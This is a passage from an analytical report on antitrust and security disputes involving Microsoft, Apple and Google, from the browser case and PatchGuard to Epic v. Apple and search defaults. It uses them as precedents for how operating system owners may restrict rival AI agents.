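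Microsoft also argued that its conduct had made no difference to its monopoly. Jackson had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have created real competition for Windows without Microsoft's interference. The appeals judges refused to require such proof, because nobody can reconstruct how a young product would have developed, and a strict rule would encourage monopolists to attack rivals earlier. They asked only whether shutting out young threats could reasonably contribute to keeping a monopoly, and whether Navigator and Java were such threats at the time. They admitted that this test was "rather edentulous", meaning toothless, and said that breaking up a company would require stronger proof.

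The government had also accused Microsoft of trying to monopolise browsers. That claim failed because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that anything would keep new competitors out of it. The law protected Navigator because Navigator threatened Windows.

Jackson had ruled that bundling the browser with Windows was illegal tying, whatever its benefits. The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach for software that other programs build on. The usual test is whether customers want the two products separately, so the first company to combine two useful products would tend to fail it. Operating system makers without a monopoly also bundled browsers, which suggested that bundling had advantages. The court sent the claim back for a trial that would weigh benefits against harms. The government dropped the claim in September 2001, so the courts never decided whether building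 a browser into Windows was illegal tying.

### The 2002 settlement

The Justice Department settled with Microsoft in November 2001. Nine states joined the settlement, while nine others and the District of Columbia sought tougher terms. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement a year later and rejected most of what the remaining states wanted.

Microsoft had to disclose the Windows APIs that its own browser and similar programs used. This was an early form of parity, the rule that rivals get the same access as the owner's product. Microsoft also had to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its servers. It could withhold details if disclosing them would compromise the security of systems such as antivirus, anti-piracy or encryption.

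PC makers gained the right to install rival programs, hide Microsoft's icons and launch other software at start-up, and Microsoft could not punish them for doing so. Users could choose rival programs as defaults, though Windows could still open Microsoft's own program when the rival lacked a technical feature that Windows reasonably needed. A committee of three technical experts with access to the Windows source code monitored compliance, but the government could not use its findings as evidence in court.

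The settlement let Microsoft keep the mixed code as long as users and PC makers could hide the browser. Massachusetts appealed this and other terms, including those on interface disclosure and enforcement. In 2004 the appeals court upheld the terms in an opinion by Chief Judge Ginsburg. The settlement was due to expire after five years, but parts of it lasted until May 2011, mainly because Microsoft took so long to write usable documentation for the server protocols.

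People still disagree about whether the settlement worked. In 2007 the Justice Department said it had, pointing to new competition from browsers such as Firefox. A group of states led by California replied that it had made little difference, since Windows still dominated PCs and Internet Explorer dominated browsing. Carl Shapiro, an economist who had testified for the states that refused to settle, argued in 2009 that the remedy had failed because it did too little to lower the applications barrier. Others credit the case more than the settlement, arguing that Microsoft, under legal scrutiny, didn't dare treat the young Google as it had treated Netscape, which is plausible but impossible to test.

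The browser market offers little evidence that the settlement worked. AOL had agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, four years before the court approved the terms. Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90% of browser use by 2003, and Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Firefox launched in 2004 and grew mainly because people downloaded it, not because PC makers used their new freedom to install it.

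### Europe's browser choice screen

The European Commission tried a more direct remedy after Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, complained in 2007 about Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows. In December 2009 Microsoft made a binding promise to offer Europeans a choice of browser for five years. From March 2010, Windows users in Europe whose default was Internet Explorer saw a screen listing up to 12 browsers, with the five most popular shown first in random order. Rob Weir, an engineer at IBM, found that the first version did not shuffle those five evenly, and Microsoft corrected it.

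People had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen by November 2010, according to the Commission. Its effect on market shares is much less clear. According to the web analytics company StatCounter, Internet Explorer's share in Europe fell from 46% in September 2009 to 40% a year later, but it had been falling before the screen appeared. Google's Chrome gained the most, rising from 5% in December 2009 to almost 15% in December 2010. In North America, which had no choice screen, Chrome had reached 13% by the same month. The comparison is rough because the two regions started from different positions, but it suggests that most of Chrome's growth had other causes, including Google's heavy promotion of it.

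A second test came by accident, when a Windows 7 update left out the screen from May 2011 to July 2012 and about 15 million users never saw it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that its daily downloads fell by 63% to 20,000 before Microsoft restored the screen, then recovered to about 50,000. Mozilla had an interest in showing that the omission did harm, but the large drop and later recovery make it likely that the screen brought Firefox users it would otherwise have missed, even if they were few compared with the whole market.

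Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on the company to report on its own compliance, and in December 2011 Microsoft reported that it was keeping its promise while the screen was missing. In March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million, its first fine for a broken commitment of this kind.

### Agents compared with browsers

An agent that runs on any operating system could make people less dependent on Windows, as Microsoft feared Navigator would. Developers had to write new programs for Navigator, whereas an agent can operate existing ones through the screen. But an agent's user can leave Windows only if those programs, or good substitutes, also run on other systems.

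Operating system owners' strongest means of control has shifted from distribution to permissions. Once Netscape had the technical information it needed, Navigator could display web pages without further permission. Microsoft hurt it mainly by controlling icons, start-up screens and distribution deals. That kind of control is weaker now that users can download an agent in about a minute, but an agent depends on permissions that the owner can narrow at any time. The owner also has a more serious security argument than Microsoft had in the 1990s, when Jackson found that binding the browser to Windows had made users less safe.

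Microsoft's rivals in AI agents are also much stronger than Netscape was. Netscape, founded in 1994, charged internet providers $15 to $20 for each copy of Navigator until Microsoft's free browser forced it to stop. It had no profitable monopoly elsewhere to fund the competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have many customers outside Windows, so the agent makers closest to Netscape's position are the small desktop specialists.

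Microsoft also has less to protect, because it depends less on Windows than it did in the 1990s. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that Windows and devices brought in $17.3 billion in Microsoft's most recent fiscal year, less than its social network LinkedIn, while cloud services brought in $98 billion. In fiscal 1995, Windows and its predecessor, MS-DOS, provided about 40% of revenue. In 1996 Microsoft threatened a PC maker over an icon. It now invites other developers to register their agents with Windows, but it still writes the rules for the agents they register.

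The 2001 test for young rivals could help a small agent maker in a US court, but only against an operating system owner with monopoly power. Windows has a much smaller share of personal computers than it had in 1999, although the court left the Mac out of the market then and might do so again. The maker would also have to show that its agent threatened the operating system. If it claimed only harm to competition among agents, it would have to show that something keeps new competitors out of the agent market, as the government failed to do for browsers. Several large companies have recently entered the agent market.

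## Microsoft, antivirus makers and the Windows kernel

In the browser case, Microsoft could rarely explain how its restrictions benefited users. Its dispute with antivirus makers, which became public in 2006, is harder to judge because its kernel restrictions made Windows safer but also hurt its competitors. The dispute is also closer to today's arguments about AI agents, because antivirus programs, like agents, need deep access to watch other programs and sometimes interfere with them.

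### Why antivirus programs ran in the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages memory, starts programs and controls the hardware. Ordinary programs run on top of it, in user mode. If one of them crashes, the user can restart it, but a serious fault in the kernel stops the whole computer, and Windows shows its "blue screen of death".

Antivirus makers wanted their tools in the kernel because software there can see everything other programs do and stop a malicious one before it starts. Some malware also hides in the kernel. Field, a Microsoft security architect, explains in the post *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* that a rootkit can alter the kernel so that neither the user nor an antivirus tool sees it. A tool running in user mode gets its information from the kernel, so a rootkit can deceive it.

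A company could run code in the kernel by writing a driver, a component that uses interfaces Microsoft has documented. It could also patch the kernel, which means overwriting Microsoft's own code. For example, an antivirus maker might change the kernel so that every request to start a program went to its own software first. Microsoft never supported patching. Windows updates often broke products that relied on it, and malware authors used the same technique.

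### PatchGuard

In 2005 Microsoft introduced Kernel Patch Protection, usually known as PatchGuard. It regularly checks whether anything has altered protected parts of the kernel, and shuts the computer down if so. It has never stopped companies from running their own drivers in the kernel. Microsoft applied it only to 64-bit versions of Windows because too many existing programs patched the kernel in 32-bit versions, while drivers for 64-bit Windows had to be rewritten anyway.

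PatchGuard drew little attention until 2006, when Microsoft was preparing to release Windows Vista. By then Microsoft was also offering its own security product, OneCare, in competition with Symantec and McAfee, whose products used the techniques that PatchGuard blocked. In an open letter quoted at length by the technology newsletter Stratechery, McAfee's chief executive warned that one company would control both the operating system and its protection, so that a single failure would expose 97% of the world's desktops. Symantec's spokesman, Cris Paden, was milder. He called PatchGuard "a good idea, but it shuts us out" in the Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006), and asked for interfaces that would let Symantec's products work alongside it.

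Microsoft replied that the rule applied to its own products too. According to Field, they could use only the interfaces available to every other vendor. Some companies had asked for an exemption for trusted vendors, but Field argued that Windows could not reliably tell trustworthy software from malicious software, and that an attacker could get around the check by bundling a trusted program with malware.

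Microsoft's security case was sound. Even a Symantec researcher, Conover, concluded in *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security* that Vista's new kernel protections, including PatchGuard, dramatically reduced the openings for attack, though he found weaknesses in them.

Microsoft's claim of equal treatment was true but less reassuring than it sounded. IT World Canada reported a note by two analysts at the research firm Gartner, who said PatchGuard did not affect Microsoft's security products because they lacked the functions it disrupted, such as intrusion prevention. At least one rival, the British security company Sophos, told the Mail & Guardian that it did not feel locked out.

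The companies also fought over Windows Security Center, a dashboard that warns users when their firewall is off or their antivirus software has stopped working. Symantec wanted to disable it on computers that ran its Norton software, arguing that two dashboards would confuse people. Microsoft answered that some large vendors did not want customers to see the alternatives. Sophos then accused Symantec of suppressing the warnings in test versions of Vista by making its software report to Security Center that all was well, even when it wasn't. Symantec's software soon stopped doing this. The accusation came from a competitor, but it is a reminder that a rival asking an operating system's owner for access may also have motives that don't serve users.

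### The compromise of 2006

Symantec denied filing a formal complaint with the European Commission and said that it was only answering questions. The Commission was already suspicious of Microsoft, which it had fined €497 million in 2004, partly for bundling a media player with Windows. In Computerwoche's *Microsoft, EU tangle over Vista security*, Commission spokesman Jonathan Todd distinguished the two cases, saying that a computer without a media player is "not the end of the world", whereas one without security is in deep trouble. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, denied that she wanted to stop Microsoft from improving security. According to The Register's *EU denies Vista vendetta* (2006), she wanted rival vendors to be able to compete on equal terms.

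On 13 October 2006, Microsoft's general counsel announced a compromise, recorded in Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006). Microsoft would keep PatchGuard but add kernel interfaces so that security companies could do by supported means what they had done by patching the kernel. It also changed Security Center so that a rival's dashboard could take over certain alerts, such as firewall warnings. Security Center would then stop showing those alerts, and would resume if the user removed the rival product. Microsoft made these changes worldwide.

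Five days after the announcement, McAfee and Symantec complained that they had seen no progress on PatchGuard, according to CDRinfo's *Firms say Microsoft fails to keep EU bargain* (2006). Microsoft published a draft of the interfaces in December, and the finished versions arrived with Vista's first service pack in early 2008, about a year after Vista went on general sale. The delay probably did little harm, because few home computers ran 64-bit Windows and Microsoft's own OneCare did not support it until November 2007. A year's delay would do far more harm to a company that makes an AI agent.

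Microsoft kept its ban on patching the kernel. In Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard*, Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, defined access to the kernel as access through documented interfaces. He said vendors believed the first set of interfaces would give them most of the functions they wanted. Roger Kay, an analyst quoted in Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs*, admired Microsoft's negotiating technique of asking its rivals what they needed and supplying it without letting them alter the kernel.

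### What Microsoft promised in 2009

Three years later, Microsoft made the Commission a broader promise about how its products would work with other companies' software. It added a clause on security software in October 2009, after feedback from security vendors, and the promise took effect on 16 December. The Commission made Microsoft's promise about browsers legally binding but accepted the interoperability promise only informally, as the legal news service Out-Law reported at the time. News reports later wrongly called the interoperability promise an EU ruling.

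The clause required Microsoft to document the Windows interfaces "that are called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" and let rivals use them. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could license it privately to security vendors, free of charge. The promise covered the antivirus products Microsoft offered at the time and their successors, which include today's Defender.

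The clause is a parity rule that ties rivals' access to what Microsoft's own products use, and it does not mention the kernel. Microsoft could have closed the kernel to all antivirus products without breaking this promise if it had rebuilt its own antivirus software to run entirely in user mode and given rivals the same user-mode interfaces. But Defender kept using kernel interfaces, so Microsoft could not close the kernel to rivals while keeping the promise. Microsoft could also end the undertaking from December 2019, with a year's notice.

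### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon's driver ran in the kernel, so when a bug made the driver crash as it read the file, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed, roughly 1% of those running Windows. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and shops could not take card payments. Staff had to repair each machine individually, because it could not stay running long enough to download a fix.

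A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not legally wall off Windows as Apple had walled off the Mac, because of the 2009 undertaking. A Commission spokesperson replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security in line with competition law and had never raised this concern before or after the outage, according to *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024). *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says* (Crofts and Hirst, 2024) reports that the EU's top competition enforcer repeated the point that September.

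The text of the undertaking mostly supports the Commission. Microsoft's remark is accurate only if walling off Windows means excluding rivals while leaving its own antivirus software in place. In Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?*, former Windows developer David Plummer, citing sources inside Microsoft, said the company had developed an advanced interface for security products but the 2009 agreement had blocked it. However, the agreement would have required Microsoft only to share such an interface.

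Stratechery blamed regulators for a different reason, arguing that they had stopped Microsoft from making a change it knew was necessary two decades earlier. This argument confuses patching the kernel with running a driver in it. Microsoft kept PatchGuard in 2006, and PatchGuard was active on the computers that failed. Falcon was a driver, and Microsoft had always allowed drivers in the kernel.

Stratechery is more persuasive on who is best placed to avoid such mistakes. It argues that Microsoft has the strongest incentive, since the public blamed it for a failure that CrowdStrike caused. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, replied that Microsoft's own security lapses had been serious, and that if everyone depended on Microsoft for protection, its next failure would do far more harm. The fault in Falcon reached only Falcon's customers, whereas a faulty Windows update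 could reach every Windows user. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, credits the opened interfaces with creating a market for security software that is now worth about $15 billion a year and has several large competitors.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

Macs did not fail in July 2024. In 2019 Apple had told developers to stop using kernel extensions, its equivalent of drivers, and to move to extensions that run in user mode, according to MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024). Security products now get information about what programs are doing through Apple's Endpoint Security framework, without running their own code in the kernel. A faulty Falcon file could still crash Falcon on a Mac, but the computer would keep running.

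Apple had an easier job than Microsoft. Windows supports much older software, which makes it harder to withdraw an interface. Apple also sells no antivirus product, so security companies had less reason to suspect its motives.

Microsoft began moving in the same direction in November 2024 with its Windows Resiliency Initiative. It required security companies to release updates gradually, which CrowdStrike had not done, and promised interfaces that would let their products work outside the kernel. In July 2025 it began a private preview of these interfaces for selected partners. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) lists CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Sophos, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure among the partner programme's members. The preview let vendors move their products out of the kernel but did not itself require them to. It is unclear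 how many products had moved by late 2026.

Some rivals fear the move will limit what their products can do. *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel*, from the security vendor ThreatDown, warns that less kernel access could weaken protection. Sophos uses five kernel drivers, two of which keep detailed records of what programs do, a function no Windows interface offered when Sophos described the drivers. The drivers also block ransomware and attempts to tamper with Sophos's own software. If Microsoft's interfaces leave out such functions, rival products will become more alike, and customers will have less reason to pay for one. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*, John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, welcomed the change and said he could see less need for outside antivirus tools if Microsoft's were strong enough.

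Much therefore depends on whether Defender leaves the kernel too. Microsoft says the process has to be "equal and transparent", according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft removes antivirus from Windows kernel*, a post on a Windows blog, expects Defender and rival products to keep working normally under the new design. Neither statement makes clear whether Defender must give up its own drivers at the same time, or use only the interfaces that rivals get.

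In the European Union, rivals no longer have to rely on the 2009 promise, because the Digital Markets Act's interoperability duty covers Windows. Microsoft's *How to submit a DMA request for Windows Data or Interoperability* describes a form that other companies can use to request access free of charge.

### Why parity works better than openness

A restriction can improve security and also harm rivals, as PatchGuard did, so evidence of one effect does not rule out the other. Complete openness protects rivals but exposes everyone to mistakes like CrowdStrike's. When an owner closes the system to others but keeps its own access, its motives remain in doubt.

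Parity means that the owner's products must follow the same rule as its competitors'. If Microsoft had to take Defender out of the kernel along with Falcon, it would lose whatever Defender can do only there. It would have little reason to accept that loss unless the gain in safety was real, and a strong reason to make the replacement interfaces good. Regulators could therefore get some evidence about the safety gain from Microsoft's choice, without having to judge the engineering themselves.

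This fails when the owner's own products do not need what the rule takes away. PatchGuard bound Microsoft and its rivals equally, but Microsoft's products did not need what it blocked. The 2009 undertaking has the same weakness, because it covers only interfaces that Microsoft's own products use. The 2006 compromise went further, since Microsoft had to ask what its rivals' products needed. The problem could be large for AI agents. If Microsoft required every agent on Windows, including Copilot, to run in an isolated container, Copilot could still reach a customer's mail and calendar through Microsoft's cloud services, while a small company's agent that works through programs on the computer would lose much of its usefulness.

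## Apple's App Store and the security defence

Apple controls the iPhone more tightly than Microsoft ever controlled Windows. It decides both what a program can access and whether people can install it at all. Until 2024, when European law began to force exceptions, ordinary iPhone apps could come only from Apple's App Store.

Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite, sued Apple in August 2020 because it wanted to run its own game store on the iPhone and take payments without giving Apple a 30% commission. Apple defended its restrictions mainly on security grounds. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held a 16-day trial in May 2021 and published her findings that September in *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021). Few courts have examined an operating system owner's security reasons so closely.

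### Apple's case for a single store

To protect iPhones from malicious software, Apple scans apps for known malware, makes developers sign their code with a certificate that identifies them, and confines each app to a sandbox. It also reviews every app before release, using automated tools and, at the time of the trial, about 500 human reviewers. Of these defences, only the review requires apps to come through the App Store.

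Epic's security expert, the computer scientist James Mickens, argued that Apple could let people install apps from outside the App Store with little loss of security. The sandbox would still keep an app away from a user's photos or contacts until the user agreed to share them.

Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, replied that attackers trick users into granting permission. Malware posing as a dating app could plausibly ask for access to photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The permission system would work as designed, but the user would still lose the photos. Gonzalez Rogers found Federighi credible on this point, and Epic never explained how an operating system could prevent such an attack. Mickens himself said that completely unrestricted installation would be "absolute mayhem".

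Human reviewers can stop some of these attacks. They check that an app matches its description and that its requests for access make sense, so they may reject a noughts and crosses game that requests health data. They also look for fraud, pirated copies and offensive content, which software cannot reliably judge because so much depends on context.

These checks would work less well on AI agents. Reviewers could still catch a fake that poses as a well-known agent. But an agent that manages someone's day has a plausible reason to request access to their mail, calendar, contacts and screen, so checking whether the access fits the purpose would exclude very few agents.

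### The Mac as an alternative

Epic's best evidence against Apple was the Mac, where users can install programs from any website. A developer can send a program to Apple for an automated malware scan, known as notarisation, and the Mac warns users about programs that have not passed it. If Apple later finds malware in a notarised program, it can revoke approval and close the developer's account.

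Apple developed the iPhone's operating system from the Mac's. Internal documents showed that it had once considered letting developers distribute signed iPhone apps themselves, and one document described this as "a policy decision". Epic also suggested that Apple could certify whole app stores, much as it already lets companies distribute apps to their own employees.

Federighi had to explain why a system that Apple considered good enough for the Mac was not good enough for the iPhone. He testified that there was "a level of malware on the Mac that we don't find acceptable". Engadget's *Apple exec Craig Federighi calls the state of Mac malware 'not acceptable'* points out that this surprised people because Apple had spent years promoting the Mac as safer than Windows. According to his testimony in MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2021), malware would overrun the iPhone if it worked the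 same way. He added that people download apps more casually on phones and keep more valuable data there. He said that 110 instances of malware got past the Mac's automated check in 2020.

Gonzalez Rogers gave Federighi's comparison little weight and suspected him of "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument". Before the trial he had testified that he had no data on how malware rates on the two systems compared. At trial he acknowledged that Apple had tools for collecting malware data only on the Mac, so there was no iPhone figure to compare with the 110.

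She also reasoned that if the Mac was less secure, this only showed the limits of automated scanning. Apple could add human review and still let developers distribute their own apps. Federighi confirmed that Apple could review an app and then return it to its developer to offer directly or through another store. This concession damaged Apple's defence, which had presented app review and exclusive distribution as a single security measure. An operating system's owner could likewise vet rival agents without controlling where people get them.

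### How well app review works

The Epic v. Apple trial produced surprisingly little evidence on how well app review works. Philip Shoemaker, who used to run app review at Apple, put its error rate at about 15% in 2015. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called that relatively small, which seems generous because the figure was six years old and her order does not separate bad apps that reviewers approved from good apps that they rejected.

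Review is weakest against apps that change their behaviour after approval, which she called "Jekyll and Hyde" apps. Fortnite was one of them. Epic hid its own payment option in an update and switched it on remotely in August 2020, after the update had passed review. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued the same day.

Reviewers also missed the XcodeGhost malware in 2015. Attackers had circulated a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, and developers who used it built malicious code into their apps without knowing it. According to internal emails disclosed during the trial, more than 2,500 apps were infected and 128 million users had downloaded them.

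An AI agent is designed to act on what it reads, so its behaviour can change after Apple has reviewed it. A reviewer cannot know how the agent will later respond to an email with hidden instructions. If the agent's model runs in a data centre, its developer can also replace the model without submitting anything to Apple.

Human reviewers catch things that software misses. Automated tools look for patterns from past attacks. Apple's head of app review, Trystan Kosmynka, testified that his team had found new kinds of threat and well-hidden features that the tools overlooked. Nobody outside Apple could check how often this happened.

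Apple publishes figures, but they mostly measure its screening effort. In May 2021, during the trial, it announced that in the previous year it had rejected or removed nearly a million problematic new apps and stopped more than $1.5 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions. A count of rejections does not show how many bad apps got through. Gonzalez Rogers made the same objection to the rejection rates that both sides cited.

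A month later, the *Washington Post* examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in the App Store and classed nearly 2% as scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from users. This outside figure is better evidence of what review misses, but it doesn't show how many scams there would be without review. Epic's examples of scams and school-shooting games in the App Store didn't show that either.

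Android allows other app stores and had higher malware rates than the iPhone. In a 2020 report, Nokia blamed fake apps in those stores. Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide how much of the difference came from the stores, because Android also had weaker sandboxing than the iPhone and no equivalent certification of apps.

### Why Epic lost

Epic's main claim was that Apple's contracts with developers unreasonably restrained trade. As in the Microsoft case, the challenger must first show harm to competition, and the company can respond by showing a genuine benefit. If it does, the challenger must prove that the company could achieve the same benefit in a substantially less restrictive way.

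Epic proved that Apple's App Store rules harmed competition. Apple had set its 30% commission almost by accident, without considering its costs, and the App Store's operating margins had exceeded 75% for years. Stores compete on personal computers, and the game store Steam lowered its commission from 30% to 20% after Epic opened a rival store.

Apple then succeeded with its security argument in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in April 2023. The appeals judges reasoned that security matters in a competition case because buyers want it, so it helps the iPhone compete with Android. In most countries, between 50% and 62% of iPhone users in Apple's surveys called security and privacy an important part of their decision to buy. Even Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, testified that he owned an iPhone partly for its security and privacy. People who prefer an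 open system can buy an Android phone instead.

That reasoning depends on buyers knowing what they are choosing. An iPhone owner can easily find out that apps come from one store, but few people choosing a laptop would know which agents can read their calendar on it.

Epic lost on the question of alternatives to the single store, though Gonzalez Rogers's order seems inconsistent here. In her findings of fact, she described other models as "readily achievable", but in her legal conclusions she held that Epic had not proved them "virtually as effective" as the single store without significantly higher costs. The burden of proof explains most of the difference. Apple's executives had suggested that human review would not scale to such models, and the order Epic requested seemed to do away with app review altogether.

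The Ninth Circuit considered two versions of the Mac model. The judges agreed that the version without human review would not protect iPhone users as well. They relied partly on Gonzalez Rogers's statement that there was "some evidence" of more malware on Macs, although she had given little weight to Federighi's testimony on the subject.

The appeal judges accepted that the Mac model with human review would clearly be as effective as Apple's existing system, because it would contain every element of that system. Epic still lost on this version because it had not explained how Apple would collect payment for developers' use of its technology. When Gonzalez Rogers asked about this in closing argument, Epic's lawyer replied that Apple could charge, but offered no workable scheme.

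Security alone did not justify the single store. Once the judges assumed that Apple would review every app wherever people got it, the remaining justification was Apple's interest in being paid. A rival agent maker bringing a similar case would need to propose a detailed alternative, including who would pay for the vetting.

The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises the test as so demanding that the courts rejected a system Apple already used on its computers. The criticism is fair on the burden of proof, since Epic had to prove the point while Apple held most of the relevant data. Under the Digital Markets Act's integrity exception, the owner has to justify its restriction instead.

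Epic, supported by the US government and 34 state attorneys general, also argued that courts should weigh a restriction's harms against its benefits even when the challenger finds no good alternative. The Ninth Circuit agreed that its precedents required this step, but doubted that the step added much and concluded that it would not have changed the result. The step could matter more for agents, because an operating system owner might defend a very damaging restriction by citing a small gain in security.

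Apple's security argument was weaker for payments. Apple claimed to prevent fraud by confirming that buyers had received the digital goods they paid for, but it only asked the developer. It also handled at most 3% of in-app purchases, so other payment companies had more data for spotting fraud. Gonzalez Rogers still accepted security as a reason for Apple's payment rule. The Ninth Circuit said this was hard to reconcile with her own findings, but it didn't have to resolve the conflict because Epic had again failed to show how Apple would be paid.

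Epic's claim that Apple was a monopolist also failed. Gonzalez Rogers defined the market as mobile game transactions, and found that Apple's share of 52% to 57% fell just short of monopoly power on the evidence she had. Epic later won a parallel case against Google before a jury.

### The order that Apple got round

Epic did win one claim, under California's unfair competition law. Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links that direct customers to other ways to pay.

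Apple allowed the links in January 2024, but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through them and restricted their placement, design and wording, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). Customers who followed a link also saw a warning screen. In internal messages, an employee recommended the phrase "external website" for the screen because it sounded scary.

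In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December, including her conclusion that Apple had acted in bad faith, but overturned the complete ban on commissions. The opinion appears in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026).

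In June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the company's conduct. The justices will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to the docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The ruling will affect any future US order that requires an operating system's owner to allow rival agents, because no judge can list in advance every fee, warning or extra step that might discourage users.

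### The parental control apps

The closest precedent for AI agents is a smaller dispute over apps that let parents limit what their children do on an iPhone. These apps needed deep access to the phone and created a real risk, and Apple removed many of them soon after launching a competing product.

The iPhone's sandbox prevents an ordinary app from blocking other apps. Several developers worked around this with mobile device management, tools that Apple built for companies and schools to manage their phones remotely. Once a parent installed a management profile on the child's phone, the developer's servers could hide apps or restrict functions. Apple had approved such apps for years.

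In September 2018 Apple added its own parental controls to the iPhone as part of a free feature called Screen Time. In April 2019 the *New York Times*, working with the data company Sensor Tower, reported that over the previous year Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental control apps. In some cases Apple had made developers remove the features that let parents control a child's apps.

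Apple replied that the apps put children's privacy and security at risk, since a management profile could expose a child's location, app use and browsing history to the company that controlled the profile. Apple said it had started looking into this use of the profiles in early 2017, well before it introduced Screen Time, and had given developers 30 days to change their apps.

An attacker who broke into one of these companies might have gained control over many children's phones, but that danger had existed throughout the years in which Apple approved the apps. The ban also did not hurt Apple's own Screen Time, which was part of the operating system and did not need device management, just as PatchGuard had not hurt Microsoft's own security products.

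In June 2019, about five weeks after the newspaper's report, Apple relaxed the rule. It let parental control apps use device management in limited cases, with its permission, if they did not sell children's data or disclose it to others. This narrower rule addressed much of the risk Apple had described, which suggests that Apple need not have removed the apps. In 2021 Apple gave developers an interface for building parental controls without device management. By then, rivals had waited about three years for a supported way to do what Screen Time did.

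Apple's motive is harder to establish. A US House subcommittee's 2020 findings on the removals quoted a senior Apple marketing executive who had called the *New York Times* article "quite incriminating" and asked whether it was true. The reaction shows how the removals looked to someone inside the company, but it is weak evidence of why the people who ordered them did so.

The Russian security company Kaspersky complained to Russia's competition authority in March 2019, after Apple told it to remove app and browser controls from its Safe Kids app. In August 2020 the authority found that Apple had abused its dominant position in iPhone app distribution. It ordered Apple to drop terms that let Apple reject apps for any reason, even if they met its requirements. In April 2021 the authority fined Apple 906 million roubles, about $12 million. Apple disputed the decision but had paid the fine by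 early 2023, according to the authority.

The Russian regulator was ruling for a Russian company against an American one, so it is not the strongest authority, but its account of the timing matches what the *New York Times* found independently. Two other developers, Kidslox and Qustodio, complained to the European Commission in 2019, and the Commission never issued a decision on the removals. Small agent makers in the same position would probably regain access sooner through publicity than through a ruling.

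### App Tracking Transparency

Apple's privacy rules can also disadvantage rivals through the design of a consent screen. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, under a policy called App Tracking Transparency. The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the policy in March 2025, and the Italian authority fined it €98.6 million that December. Both objected that Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law by itself, so many apps had to show a second request, and users willing to share their data had to agree twice but could refuse in one step. Neither objected to the aim of giving people control over their data. The French authority also found that Apple had asked users for less when it collected data for its own advertising. Apple maintained that it held itself to a higher standard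 than other developers. The regulators could reach their conclusions largely by comparing the screens, without deciding how harmful tracking is. They could similarly compare the screens users see when connecting Siri and a rival agent to their mail.

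## Google's default settings and installation warnings

Comparing consent screens can show that an operating system's owner treats rivals unequally, but it can't show how many users they lose as a result. The best measurements of those losses come from disputes over Google, which pays to be the default search engine on other companies' products, ties its own apps to Android, and warns people who install software from outside its app store.

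### The US search case

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its deals to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for these deals in 2021, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, earned less than half as much in 2022, according to JD Supra's *Google's Default Distribution Deals*. Apple received about 36% of the revenue from the searches its devices sent to Google. Phone makers that wanted Google's apps on Android also had to preinstall Google Search and put it on the home screen.

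In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024) quotes his finding that the deals "impair rivals' opportunities to compete". Google argued that people use its search engine because it is better and that they can switch with a click. Google's payments for default placement show that it expected defaults to matter, but not how many people would have chosen its search engine anyway.

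The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and offer users a choice screen. Mehta rejected all three in September 2025. Google can still pay to be the default if the deal is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Mehta feared that a ban on payments would seriously harm the companies that receive them. He ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

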